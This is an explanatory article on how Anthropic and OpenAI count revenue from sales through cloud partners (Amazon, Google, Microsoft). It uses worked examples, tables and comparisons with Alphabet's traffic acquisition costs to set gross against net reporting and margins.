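| Gross margin (gross profit ÷ revenue) | 50% | 30% | 37.5% |
| Profit margin (profit ÷ revenue) | 30% | 30% | 37.5% |

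Profit is again the same on either basis, as RevenueHub, an accounting reference site, says it usually will be.

The first column, which follows the method The Decoder attributes to Anthropic, has the highest gross margin of the three. Investors often use gross margin to judge how profitable a software company could become as it grows. Someone comparing the 50% margin with a net-reporting rival's 37.5% would conclude that the first company's models cost less to run, even though the costs are identical.

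If the developer is losing money, gross reporting makes its profit margin look better. Suppose running the model costs $90. The developer loses $10 either way, which is 10% of its $100 in gross revenue but 12.5% of its $80 in net revenue.

Gross and net growth rates can differ too. Suppose a developer has $100 of direct sales and $100 of sales through a partner that keeps 20%. If only the partner sales double, gross revenue rises from $200 to $300, or 50%, while net revenue rises from $180 to $260, or 44%. The two rates would be equal if direct and partner sales grew at the same pace.

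A change in the partner's share affects net revenue but not gross revenue. If the partner starts keeping $30 of each $100 sale instead of $20, net revenue falls from $80 to $70. Gross revenue stays at $100, and the extra $10 appears only in expenses, where an investor who looks mainly at gross revenue would miss it.

### How Google reports payments to its partners

Investors have long dealt with the same issue at Google. When an advertiser pays Google to place an ad on a newspaper's website, Google generally counts the whole payment as revenue, because it considers that it controls the ad space before the advertiser gets it. Google then pays most of the money to the newspaper, and calls such payments traffic acquisition costs.

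Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of $402.8 billion in 2025, including $294.7 billion from advertising. Its traffic acquisition costs were $59.9 billion, or 20.3% of advertising revenue. Analysts often subtract these costs to see how much of the revenue Google keeps, which in this case is $342.9 billion. Operating profit is $129.0 billion on either basis, but the operating margin rises from 32% to almost 38% when the costs are subtracted from revenue.

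Subtracting all of these costs removes more revenue than net reporting would, though, because traffic acquisition costs also include payments to browser providers, phone makers and mobile carriers that send people to Google's search engine. Google sells the resulting search advertisements itself, so it would count their full price either way. The payments to these companies must make up at least half of total traffic acquisition costs, because Google's revenue from advertisements on partner sites and apps was only $29.8 billion. Switching only the partner-site advertisements to a net basis would remove between $15 billion and $30 billion, or 4% to 7% of Alphabet's revenue.

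Anyone adjusting an AI developer's revenue needs to make the same distinction. For example, Anthropic's computing bill from Amazon and Google is an ordinary cost whether revenue is reported gross or net, so subtracting it would make the company look much too small.

Alphabet includes its partner payments in cost of revenue, as in the middle column of the table, so they reduce its gross margin. Because it also discloses the total, analysts can make the adjustment without guessing.

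### How similar companies can reach different answers

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* quotes Francine McKenna, an accounting professor who writes the newsletter The Dig, as saying that two companies "with the same business model" can "come to a different conclusion". She says this is because their contracts with customers and the arguments they made to the SEC may differ.

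The first reason is straightforward, because companies apply the rule to particular contracts. The examples from FASB, PwC and Deloitte suggest which terms matter most:

| Contract term | Favours the developer as principal | Favours the cloud company as principal |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of use | The customer accepts the developer's terms | The customer deals only with the cloud company |
| Failures | The developer must fix the service or compensate the customer | The cloud company must do so |
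| Price | The developer sets it | The cloud company sets it and owes the developer an agreed amount |
| Use of the model | The cloud company needs the developer's permission for new uses | The cloud company can use the model as it likes |
| What the customer gets | The developer's model, largely unchanged | A new service that uses the model as one part |

The last row requires more than help with setup. Deloitte says that configuration, training and connecting the software to a customer's other systems typically don't turn a reseller into a principal. Its example of a company that does qualify is a cybersecurity firm that builds another firm's software into its own platform and whose customers don't know the other firm is involved.

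Differences of this kind could explain why Anthropic regards itself as the principal while OpenAI treats Microsoft as the main provider on Azure. The transactions may be less similar than they look, although *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (Patience, 2026) describes them as economically similar. In the PwC and Deloitte examples of a seller acting as an agent, the seller keeps 20% and the software company gets 80%. OpenAI reportedly gets only 20% of what customers pay on Azure, which looks more like a royalty. That percentage is a reason to suspect a different kind of contract, though it isn't conclusive.

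McKenna's second reason leaves more room for doubt, because it means two companies might report similar contracts differently. Lucas Ward, who runs the financial verification company Oath, told Axios that accounting is "more of an art than a science", but that is too strong for clear cases. A developer whose partner sets the price, writes the terms and takes responsibility for failures would struggle to justify calling itself the principal.

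But contracts can easily be mixed. For example, the developer might set a list price that the cloud company is free to discount, and each company might be responsible for different kinds of failure. Careful accountants could disagree about whether the developer should report $100 or $80 under such a contract.

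## How Anthropic counts sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft

Anthropic's cloud contracts, as the company describes them, are less mixed. In its S-1, Anthropic plans to "establish direct contractual relationships with our customers while paying a fee to each CSP" (cloud service provider, here Amazon, Google or Microsoft), as quoted in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026). By that description, the customer is Anthropic's and the cloud partner earns a commission, as in PwC's example of a software company selling through an online marketplace. Anthropic therefore reports the customer's whole payment as revenue.

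### From the customer's bill to Anthropic's accounts

Cloud customers can buy Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry, which all offer models from several developers. Suppose a bank uses Claude on Bedrock. The bank has a contract with Anthropic and pays a price Anthropic sets, but Amazon measures the bank's use, adds $100 to its monthly bill and collects the money. If Amazon's fee is $16, close to the average for 2025, Anthropic is left with $84 but records $100 of revenue and a $16 expense. Amazon probably earns more than $16 from the sale, because Anthropic also buys computing from it.

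The payment follows much the same path at Google and Microsoft, but the three services differ in who runs the model. Amazon runs Bedrock's copies of Claude in accounts that Anthropic cannot access, and Google also hosts Claude on its own cloud. When Microsoft added Claude to Foundry in November 2025, Anthropic continued to run the model, while Microsoft provided access and billed customers. Microsoft is therefore easier to describe as a mere sales channel than Amazon is.

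Anthropic may not receive its $84 in cash. Zinner (2026) explains in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that Amazon still holds $6.2 billion of interest-free loans to the company. These should have turned into shares, but that would have taken Amazon above its 12% ownership limit. When the loans fall due, Amazon can recover them by withholding money it owes Anthropic under certain commercial agreements. If those agreements include Bedrock, Amazon could keep the $84 and reduce the loan by the same amount, and Anthropic would still report $100 of revenue.

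Zinner notes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft also use Claude themselves, either internally or in their own products. If Microsoft built Claude into an office assistant and charged subscribers $30 a month, Anthropic's customer would be Microsoft, and Anthropic would count only what Microsoft paid it. The gross basis applies to contracts in which a customer buys access to Claude through a cloud marketplace. The Decoder's summary of The Information's report therefore slightly overstates the practice when it describes Anthropic as booking all cloud sales as its own revenue.

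### The reasons Anthropic gives

Reuters saw a confidential draft of Anthropic's S-1 in September 2026, a month before the company published it. According to 金融界's *近半AI创收系于亚马逊与谷歌* (2026), a Chinese account of the Reuters report, Anthropic recognises the full value of marketplace contracts because it sets the price and delivers the service. It records the cloud companies' fees as an operating expense called "sales, marketing and partnerships". After OpenAI criticised this method in June, Anthropic replied that it followed established accounting practice and was the principal in these sales.

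Anthropic thus claims two of the three indicators in the accounting standard, main responsibility and freedom to set the price. The public S-1 and the draft describe the same basic arrangement, a direct contract and a fee.

The method has also got through the listing process, which is some evidence in its favour. The SEC reviews a company's accounting before it lets shares go on sale, and reviewers would presumably have objected if they thought Anthropic was overstating its revenue by hundreds of millions of dollars. The review is not an endorsement, however, and the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard warning that the SEC has not passed judgment on the accuracy or adequacy of the prospectus.

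The letters between the SEC and Anthropic should be more informative, since Axios expects them to contain the company's justification for its accounting. The SEC normally waits at least 20 business days after a registration takes effect before releasing such letters, so for a company that listed on 19 November they are not due until mid-December.

### How much revenue comes through the clouds

In two years, Anthropic went from selling almost everything directly to selling nearly half through cloud marketplaces. The revenue figures below come from Rijo. The cloud shares for 2023 to 2025 come from 金融界, and the share for 2026 comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Multiplying revenue by cloud share gives approximate cloud sales.

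| Period | Revenue | Share through cloud marketplaces | Cloud sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | 11% | about $5 million |
| 2024 | $386 million | 32% | about $124 million |
| 2025 | $4.585 billion | 47% | about $2.16 billion |
| January–June 2026 | $16.286 billion | 48% | about $7.8 billion |

The 2025 share covers Amazon and Google, while the 2026 share also includes Microsoft, according to 星島日報's *Anthropic依賴三大巨頭* (2026). Even with Microsoft included, the share rose by only one percentage point. Microsoft's sales of Claude may have been small, or the combined share of Amazon and Google may have fallen. Either way, Anthropic's direct sales grew about as fast as its cloud sales, so growth in cloud sales can't explain much of its revenue growth in 2026.

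Anthropic's cloud sales grew about seventeenfold between 2024 and 2025, while its direct sales grew about ninefold. Reporting the cloud sales net would therefore have lowered the company's growth rate for 2025, but not by much, because direct sales alone grew faster than almost any established company's total sales.

Anthropic reports that its customers owed it $909 million at the end of 2025. According to 金融界, third parties were responsible for collecting 60% of that (about $545 million), up from 42% a year earlier. Anthropic warned in the filing that a dispute or delay in collecting these payments could hurt its cash flow, even though it has its own contracts with the customers.

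The cloud companies' share of unpaid bills (60%) was higher than their share of revenue (47%), but this need not mean that they pay slowly. Subscribers, who brought in $789 million in 2025, mostly pay in advance and so leave few unpaid bills. Consumption fees came to about $3.8 billion. If nearly all of the $2.16 billion in cloud sales were consumption fees, the clouds accounted for about 57% of those fees, close to their share of unpaid bills.

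Gross reporting also affects Anthropic's disclosure of its large customers. In 2025, two unnamed customers each provided 12% of its revenue, or about $550 million. Because Anthropic treats the bank in the example as its customer, the bank's spending doesn't count towards Amazon's total. If Amazon and Google were buying Claude and reselling it, they would be the customers. Together they would have accounted for about 43% of Anthropic's revenue, net of their fees.

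An investor worried about dependence on a few companies should look at both figures. If Amazon stopped offering Claude, the bank might keep using it by buying directly from Anthropic or through Google. But moving would take work, and some customers would switch to another model on Bedrock instead. The customers in the 12% figure carry a different risk, since many of Anthropic's largest customers have no long-term contract, according to 金融界.

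### What the cloud companies charge

Anthropic paid Amazon and Google about $351 million in distribution fees in 2025, or roughly 16 cents for each dollar of sales through their marketplaces. Reuters calculated the $351 million from the draft filing, according to *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*. The fees equaled 7.7% of Anthropic's total revenue that year, so reporting revenue net of them would have reduced it from $4.585 billion to about $4.23 billion.

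Sixteen cents is an average for Amazon and Google, which may charge quite different rates. Sales to large customers may also have special terms. The average doesn't show how the contracts calculate the fee.

The simplest contract would give the cloud partner a fixed percentage of sales. The partner could instead receive a share of gross profit, which is the customer's payment minus the cost of running the model. Either arrangement could have produced the 2025 average. For example, if running Claude cost 68 cents per dollar of sales, a partner entitled to half the gross profit would have received half of the remaining 32 cents, or 16 cents.

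That cost is believable for 2025. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the tokens Anthropic served to customers cost $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, up 135% from a year earlier. The cost in the first half of 2025 was therefore about $1.02 billion, on revenue of $1.163 billion, or 88 cents per dollar of revenue. By the first half of 2026, it had fallen to 15 cents. An average of 68 cents for 2025 would be on the high side, given how much of that year's revenue came in the second half, but it is possible.

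The two formulas give very different results for 2026:

- With a fee of 16% of sales, Anthropic would have paid about $1.3 billion on the first half's $7.8 billion of cloud sales.
- With half the gross profit, it would have paid about 43 cents per dollar, or $3.3 billion.

Anthropic's total costs are consistent with either amount. Its operating loss for the half-year was $693 million, so its operating costs were about $17 billion. Zinner puts computing and infrastructure costs at 55% of revenue, or $9 billion, which leaves $8 billion for everything else. About $2.2 billion of that was share-based pay.

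The lower amount is more likely. In August, Axios quoted a source familiar with Anthropic's finances who expected net reporting to reduce revenue by 6% to 10%. With 48% of revenue coming through the clouds, that range implies fees of 12 to 21 cents per dollar of cloud sales. Fees of 43 cents would have reduced revenue by about 20%. The source may have used the 2025 accounts, in which case the estimate would not cover 2026. But a source who knew that the fees had more than doubled as a share of revenue would probably not have given such a low range.

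It is unclear whether partners receive a fixed percentage of sales or a share of gross profit. If they receive a share of gross profit, they take part of the savings when Anthropic finds a cheaper way to run Claude, which they would not under a fixed percentage of sales. Anthropic's cloud sales would then become less profitable relative to its direct sales as the technology improved.

### What the choice of expense line does to gross margin

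Anthropic counts its fees to cloud partners as sales and marketing expenses, so they don't reduce its gross margin (the percentage of revenue left after cost of revenue). The table uses Kahn's cost figure to estimate how much this affects the margin in the first half of 2026. Amounts are in billions of dollars, and the estimate assumes that the cloud partners still charged 16% of sales.

| | Fees in sales and marketing (Anthropic's method) | Fees in cost of revenue | Net basis |
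|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 16.3 | 16.3 | 15.0 |
| Cost of revenue | 2.4 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Gross profit | 13.9 | 12.6 | 12.6 |
| Gross margin | 85% | 77% | 84% |
| Operating loss | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Moving the fees into cost of revenue would lower gross margin by eight percentage points, while switching to the net basis would lower it by only one. The choice of expense line therefore matters far more for comparing gross margins, although much of the public argument has been about gross and net revenue. If the partners took half of the gross profit, the margin in the middle column would be about 65%.

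Anthropic's method can also hide a shift in sales toward cloud partners. If customers move $1 billion of their spending from Anthropic's own service to Bedrock, revenue and gross margin stay the same, although Anthropic pays Amazon another $160 million. That cost appears only in sales and marketing expenses, where it is mixed with advertising and salaries.

There is a fair argument for counting the cloud companies' fees as a sales and marketing expense. If Anthropic sold everything itself, it would need many more salespeople, and their pay would go under sales and marketing. The cloud companies do that job for a fee. In the draft filing, Anthropic argued that their sales networks let it reach customers on a scale that no single organisation could easily match. Patience reports that Anthropic treats the cloud companies as distribution channels, and a fee to a distribution channel is naturally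 a selling cost.

But the fee resembles the cost of running the model more than a salesperson's pay, because Anthropic owes it on every token the bank buys for as long as the bank stays on Bedrock, and can't cut it in a bad year without losing the sales. Alphabet has to pay its partners in a similar way and includes those payments in cost of revenue. A cautious investor should probably do the same with Anthropic's fees, wherever the company reports them.

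A larger weakness of the 85% gross margin is that it depends on how Anthropic divides its computing costs. Rijo quotes the company as managing its computing power "as a single, fungible pool", so the same chips can serve customers one day and train a new model the next. Serving customers belongs in cost of revenue, and training belongs in research. If Anthropic had assigned another $1.3 billion of computing to customers, the margin would have fallen as much as it would from moving the partner fees. If it had assigned all $9 billion, the margin would have been 45%.

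Kahn gives $9.7 billion for the computing and infrastructure used in research. Adding the $2.4 billion for serving customers gives $12.1 billion, well above Zinner's total of about $9 billion. Perhaps the $9.7 billion includes researchers' salaries and other costs, in which case the $2.4 billion would not be affected. The 85% would still be an estimate, not a margin that Anthropic has published.

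### Are the cloud companies really only sales channels?

Anthropic's best evidence is that it contracts with the customer and sets the price. According to 金融界, Anthropic warned in the draft filing that the cloud providers can see its pricing and commercial terms, and that this might affect how they allocate computing power and how hard they promote its products. The warning supports the claim that Anthropic sets the price, because Anthropic would have no reason to worry about Amazon seeing the price of Claude on Bedrock if Amazon had set it.

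Anthropic also bears a risk somewhat like that of a shop with unsold stock, because it would still have to pay for unused computers if demand for Claude collapsed. It has promised to spend at least $110.0 billion with Amazon, $114.5 billion with Google and $44.9 billion with Microsoft over the coming years. These minimums apply "regardless of actual usage", according to the filing quoted by Zinner. Anthropic's customers have committed to much less, and Kahn reports that many can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice.

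This evidence is weaker than the size of the commitments suggests. Anthropic also uses the computing power to train models and serve its direct customers, so it would need much of it even if it sold nothing through Bedrock. Under the accounting standard, the relevant risk is on the particular service the customer buys, not on computing in general.

McKenna, the accounting professor, told Axios that the choice between principal and agent depends on who controls the client relationship and who is ultimately responsible for delivering the product. On the first criterion, the cloud companies look like the principal. The bank was probably using Amazon's cloud long before it tried Claude. Amazon's staff may have suggested the model, and Amazon sends the bill and chases late payments.

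However, the standard's test is narrower and depends on who controls the *service* before the customer gets it. A shopping centre may attract nearly all of a shoe shop's customers and take a percentage of its sales, but it doesn't control the shoes. Billing the customer doesn't establish control either, since the reseller in Deloitte's software example collected the money and was still only an agent.

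Competition between the companies is also less important than it seems. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer their own models and could steer customers towards them. That gives them considerable power over Anthropic's sales, but not the right to decide what Claude does or what it costs, just as a supermarket doesn't control a coffee brand merely because it could replace it with its own.

The strongest objection to treating Anthropic as the principal concerns Bedrock and Vertex AI, where the cloud company runs the model. When the bank sends Claude a question through Bedrock, Amazon keeps the service working, and Anthropic can't step in to repair it. In Deloitte's example, the software company was the principal largely because it ran the service and was responsible for failures. Anthropic can't fully rely on that reasoning for Bedrock, although it could for Foundry as Microsoft first offered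 it.

Anthropic can still argue that Amazon is its contractor, like the manufacturer in FASB's machine example. That argument depends on whether Amazon may use its copies of Claude only as Anthropic directs. If Amazon could repackage the model as it liked, Anthropic would look more like a licensor and should count only the $84 it receives from the $100 sale as revenue.

The direct contracts and Anthropic's control over prices make it more likely that Amazon is a contractor. When a cloud company wants to put Claude into its own product, it buys the model as a customer, which suggests that its role as a marketplace does not already give it that right. On the public evidence, gross reporting is a reasonable choice for all three clouds. The case for it is weakest for Bedrock and Vertex AI, and would be weaker still if a contract made Amazon or Google alone responsible to the customer for failures.

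## How OpenAI counts its payments to Microsoft and its sales through Azure

OpenAI's arrangement with Microsoft is more complicated than Anthropic's with its cloud partners, because until April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft each paid the other 20% of certain sales. Zitron's *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference and Its Revenue Share* quotes a report by The Verge that Microsoft's share covered both ChatGPT and the direct access to models that OpenAI sells to developers. The Decoder's *Leaked finances hint that OpenAI's inference may be swallowing its revenue* says that, besides OpenAI's share of Azure sales, Microsoft paid it roughly 20% of revenue from the Bing search engine.

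### Following $100 through each sale

Revenue alone doesn't show how much OpenAI made from each kind of sale, because the company that paid the running costs depended on the kind of sale. When a subscriber used ChatGPT, Microsoft billed OpenAI for the computing, on top of taking its 20% share of the revenue.

When a bank spent $100 on OpenAI's models through Azure, Microsoft kept $80. Microsoft ran the service, so it paid the cost of answering the bank's questions out of that $80.

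The table compares the two sales, assuming that it costs $50 to run the model in each case.

| | $100 spent on ChatGPT | $100 spent through Azure, before the April 2026 change |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue | $100 | $20 |
| OpenAI's payment to Microsoft under the revenue share | $20 | $0 |
| What OpenAI keeps before running costs | $80 | $20 |
| OpenAI's cost of running the model | $50 | $0 |
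| What OpenAI has left | $30 | $20 |

The ChatGPT sale added five times as much to OpenAI's revenue as the Azure sale but left it with only one and a half times as much money. If running the model had cost $60, OpenAI would have kept the same amount from either sale, and at any higher cost it would have kept more from the Azure sale.

### Why OpenAI treats Microsoft as the principal on Azure

The Decoder reports that OpenAI regards Microsoft as the main provider on Azure, which would mean that Microsoft passes the control test. OpenAI has not published its reasoning, but the known terms of the partnership mostly support this view.

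Microsoft's licence is the best evidence that OpenAI's $20 was a royalty. Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to the SEC, says the company holds rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, "including models and infrastructure, for integration into our products". Microsoft can therefore build its own service around an OpenAI model and sell it. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) gives the Azure OpenAI service as an example. A contractor working on OpenAI's behalf would not normally have this freedom, and Anthropic's cloud partners apparently don't have it either.

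Microsoft was also the only cloud company with the right to sell OpenAI's models. This is weaker evidence that Microsoft controlled the service, because a manufacturer can give one distributor exclusive rights and still control the product. It would help to know who set Azure's prices and whose terms customers accepted, but the contracts are not public. If Microsoft did control the service, the accounting standard would not have allowed OpenAI to count the other $80. OpenAI's lower figure would then result from the licence it granted and would not show that it is more cautious than Anthropic.

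OpenAI's payment to Microsoft is simpler to count. A ChatGPT subscriber buys from OpenAI, which sets the price and provides the service. Microsoft's 20% share is a cost to OpenAI, like rent that a shop pays as a percentage of its sales, and companies normally report revenue before subtracting such costs. The cost is heavy, and *OpenAI’s trillion-dollar question* (Mawson, 2026) reports that market watchers list it among the company's structural problems, alongside thin margins and continuing losses.

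### What the leaked payment records contain

The most detailed figures for the revenue share come from internal documents that Zitron published in late 2025. They give the amount OpenAI owed Microsoft for each quarter from January 2024 to September 2025. The table multiplies these amounts by five, which would give OpenAI's revenue if they were a full 20% of it, and compares the results with other reports of OpenAI's revenue.

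| Period | Revenue share to Microsoft | Revenue implied at 20% | Revenue from other reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $493.8 million | $2.47 billion | $3.7 billion |
| January–June 2025 | $454.7 million | $2.27 billion | $4.3 billion |
| July–September 2025 | $411.1 million | $2.06 billion | — |

Zitron could not explain the gap. He suggested that OpenAI's revenue might be very different from what people believed, and wrote that he could not see how it would reach the projected $13 billion for 2025. But in June 2026, *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) reported that revenue had in fact reached $13.07 billion in 2025, up from $3.7 billion in 2024, based on audited accounts that the Financial Times verified. The payment records therefore can't be used to estimate OpenAI's revenue.

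One likely reason for the gap is that the leaked amounts are net. The Decoder, citing TechCrunch, reports that Microsoft subtracted what it owed OpenAI for Azure and Bing from what OpenAI owed it. If OpenAI owed $200 million and Microsoft owed $50 million, the records would show $150 million.

This explanation can be tested on the first half of 2025. Let *x* be Microsoft's payments to OpenAI in millions of dollars. OpenAI's revenue of $4,300 million includes *x*, but Microsoft takes its 20% only from the rest, so

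> 20% × (4,300 − *x*) − *x* = 454.7

which gives *x* ≈ 338. Microsoft would have owed OpenAI about $338 million for those six months. But according to Zitron's report on the audited accounts, Microsoft paid OpenAI only $303 million in all of 2025.

Netting alone doesn't reconcile the two sources unless the $303 million leaves out amounts that the companies had already offset against each other. Some of OpenAI's revenue may have been exempt from the revenue share. SoftBank, an OpenAI investor, paid OpenAI $867 million in 2025, and a contract of that size might have had its own terms. The leaked records may also be incomplete. Timing is an unlikely cause, because Zitron says the amounts belong to the quarters in which OpenAI incurred them, regardless of when it paid.

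### What the accounts and Microsoft's filings add

The $303 million is the best available figure for what OpenAI earned from Azure sales, though it is probably a little too high because it may include revenue from Bing. At a 20% share, it corresponds to at most about $1.5 billion of Azure sales. OpenAI's other revenue was almost $12.8 billion, much of it from ChatGPT subscriptions. The Information also found that, during the three years when Microsoft had exclusive rights, businesses bought more access to the models directly from OpenAI than from Microsoft.

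Far more money went the other way. OpenAI's expenses to Microsoft in 2025 were $17.2 billion, about 57 times what Microsoft paid it. Zitron breaks them down as follows:

- $10.59 billion in research and development, which he believes is mostly the cost of training models
- $6.05 billion in cost of revenue
- $527 million in sales and marketing
- $42 million in general and administrative expenses

The revenue share isn't listed on its own line. A full 20% of $12.8 billion would be about $2.55 billion, which is much too large to be included in the last two lines. Even the leaked amount for the first nine months, $866 million, is too large. It would be odd to record a percentage of sales under research, so most of the revenue share is probably in cost of revenue.

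If OpenAI counts Microsoft's revenue share as a cost of revenue, its gross margin looks lower relative to Anthropic's, because Anthropic records its payments to cloud partners as a sales and marketing expense. OpenAI's cost of revenue was $7.5 billion in 2025, which gives a gross margin of 43%. Moving $2.55 billion of revenue share into sales and marketing would raise the margin to 62%. The increase would be smaller if OpenAI paid less than the full 20%, as the leaked records suggest.

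More recent figures come from Microsoft, but they combine several kinds of payment. Microsoft reported $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the twelve months to June 2026, "inclusive of revenue sharing payments", in a filing quoted in Where's Your Ed At's *Microsoft disclosures suggest OpenAI sales account for around 70% of FY26 AI*. Much of this was OpenAI's computing bill, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft’s AI business is booming*. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports another $10 billion for the three months through September, about 11% of Microsoft's total revenue.

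OpenAI's run rate was reportedly above $40 billion in August, so its revenue for the quarter was probably around $10 billion. Microsoft's 20% share of that would be about $2 billion, leaving about $8 billion of Microsoft's $10 billion in revenue from OpenAI for computing and other services. The two companies' totals are similar by coincidence, and Microsoft's whole total should not be read as a share of OpenAI's sales.

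### How the terms changed

The partnership began in 2019, and Microsoft has since invested about $13 billion in OpenAI. The Information reported in October 2024 that OpenAI paid Microsoft 20% of its revenue. The Information's *OpenAI Plans to Slash Revenue Share to Microsoft After Restructuring* described OpenAI's plan to reduce that share after becoming a for-profit business.

In October 2025, the companies revised their contract for that restructuring, but the rate stayed at 20%. Microsoft said only that OpenAI would make the payments over a longer period. The payments were to end when OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that rivals or exceeds human intelligence. OpenAI also promised to spend $250 billion on Azure, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's cloud computing work.

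In February 2026 OpenAI made a large deal with Amazon, which Foley says Microsoft appeared ready to dispute, though it took no legal action. Two months later OpenAI and Microsoft changed their contract again. OpenAI (2026) announced the new terms on 27 April:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's revenue share payments to OpenAI | 20% of its sales of OpenAI's models | None |
| OpenAI's revenue share payments to Microsoft | 20%, ending when OpenAI achieves AGI | Same percentage through 2030, whatever OpenAI's technical progress, up to a total cap |
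| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products | Exclusive | Non-exclusive, through 2032 |
| OpenAI's sales through other clouds | Restricted by Microsoft's exclusive rights | Allowed for all products |

Microsoft remains OpenAI's main cloud partner, and new products will appear on Azure first unless Microsoft can't support them and chooses not to. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026), Microsoft was compensated for losing exclusivity by no longer having to pay OpenAI. OpenAI gave up its income from Azure in exchange for the right to sell through Amazon and Google.

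Removing the AGI condition makes the payments easier to predict, because forecasters no longer have to guess whether OpenAI has achieved AGI. Quartz (2026) points out that Microsoft also no longer has to assess this before working out what the companies owe each other.

### How much the cap could save

The Information put the cap at $38 billion, according to Business Today's *OpenAI-Microsoft cap AI revenue-sharing payouts at $38 billion* (2026). OpenAI's announcement doesn't give a figure. At a 20% revenue share, OpenAI would reach the $38 billion cap after $190 billion of revenue. It would then keep all of a ChatGPT customer's $100 payment, before running costs, instead of $80.

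Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn* repeats an estimate that the cap could save OpenAI $97 billion through 2030. This implies that OpenAI would have paid $135 billion without a cap, which is 20% of $675 billion in revenue. That revenue would average $135 billion a year from 2026 to 2030, compared with a run rate of about $50 billion in November 2026. The estimated saving depends on that growth forecast. If OpenAI's sales stayed at $50 billion a year, it would pay Microsoft $10 billion a year and take almost four years to reach the cap, so the saving would be small.

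It is also unclear whether payments made before April count towards the $38 billion. If they do, OpenAI will reach the cap sooner.

The cap won't change OpenAI's reported revenue, because the company reports revenue before subtracting Microsoft's share. But once OpenAI reaches the cap, its profit will rise by 20 cents for each dollar of sales on which it used to pay the full share.

### Azure sales no longer add to OpenAI's revenue

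The March 2026 description of OpenAI's accounting is now out of date. At that time, a $100 Azure sale added $20 to OpenAI's revenue, which was the share Microsoft paid it. Once Microsoft stops paying that share, such a sale adds nothing to OpenAI's revenue.

OpenAI's statement doesn't give a separate effective date for this change, but the wording that Microsoft "will no longer pay a revenue share to OpenAI" suggests that the payments stopped on or soon after 27 April. If they stopped that day, the first four-week period without Azure income ended on 24 May, and every run rate calculated since then excludes Azure.

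The loss was probably small. Microsoft's payments of $303 million were 2.3% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue. The same percentage of the $25 billion run rate reported in March is about $580 million. If the payments were about 8% of revenue, as the leaked records imply, the loss would be about $2 billion.

The change can't explain much of OpenAI's slow growth in the spring, when four times its quarterly revenue was barely above the February run rate. Only 65 days of the quarter came after the amendment, so the missing Azure income would have added only about $0.4 billion to the quadrupled revenue at 2.3%, and about $1.6 billion even at 8%.

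Profit falls by nearly as much as revenue, though, because OpenAI had almost no running costs on these sales. Losing this $580 million therefore reduces profit more than losing $580 million of ChatGPT subscriptions would. The amount is still small compared with OpenAI's 2025 operating loss of $20.9 billion.

In June 2025 an OpenAI spokesperson told CNBC that the company had $10 billion in annual recurring revenue, excluding licensing revenue and large one-time deals. That figure therefore left out Microsoft's Azure payments, whereas the method reported in March 2026 started from total revenue and included them. The payments seem to have dropped out of the run rate again after April. Each change is small next to the company's growth, but the figures don't all count the same revenue.

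The new terms also give OpenAI a strong reason to win customers away from Azure. If the bank moves its $100 of spending from Azure to OpenAI's own service, OpenAI's revenue rises by $100, compared with $80 under the old terms. Some of OpenAI's growth since April may therefore come from customers leaving Azure rather than from new spending, and its published run rates don't show how much.

### How OpenAI counts sales through Amazon

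Amazon is the obvious alternative for such customers. In February it announced plans to invest $50 billion in OpenAI and became the only outside cloud company to distribute OpenAI Frontier, a platform for building and managing teams of AI agents. Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* quotes an internal memo in which OpenAI's revenue chief, Denise Dresser, called demand through the Amazon partnership "frankly staggering". She wrote that the Microsoft partnership had limited OpenAI's ability to reach businesses, many of which use Amazon Bedrock.

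OpenAI has not published how it counts sales through Bedrock, and its S-1 is still confidential. Its treatment of Azure doesn't show how it should count them, because accountants apply the control test to each contract. If OpenAI sets the price on Bedrock and is responsible to the customer for the service, it should report the full sale, which is the method the same memo criticised Anthropic for using. If Amazon has a licence to build and price its own service, OpenAI should report only what Amazon pays it.

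Dresser wrote in the memo that OpenAI was building the partnership into "a scaled distribution channel", which is similar to how Anthropic describes its own cloud partners. The phrase is weak evidence about the accounting, because a sales executive can call a company a distribution channel whether or not that company controls the service.

OpenAI may also owe Microsoft 20% of its Bedrock revenue under their revenue share, but the April announcement doesn't define which revenue the percentage applies to. In a hypothetical $100 sale where Amazon kept $20, OpenAI would owe Microsoft $20 if the percentage applied to the full price, leaving OpenAI $60 before running costs. If it applied only to the $80 that Amazon passed on, OpenAI would owe $16 and have $64 left.

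Mills found that OpenAI's September run rate of nearly $70 billion counted partner sales the way Anthropic does. OpenAI's usual figure was about $20 billion lower, so it must leave out much of what customers pay through partners. OpenAI could be reporting Bedrock sales net, but it could also be reporting them in full if the $20 billion difference came from Azure.

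## What the figures look like on a common basis

### The memo that put a number on the difference

On 6 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its revenue run rate had passed $30 billion, in a statement that Willison quotes. OpenAI's was around $24 billion, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Exec Reveals New Strategy in Leaked Memo*. The following Sunday, OpenAI's revenue chief, Denise Dresser, told staff in a memo that Anthropic's figure was "inflated" by about $8 billion. According to Drecksler (2026), she objected that Anthropic counts in its revenue the part of each sale that goes to Amazon and Google.

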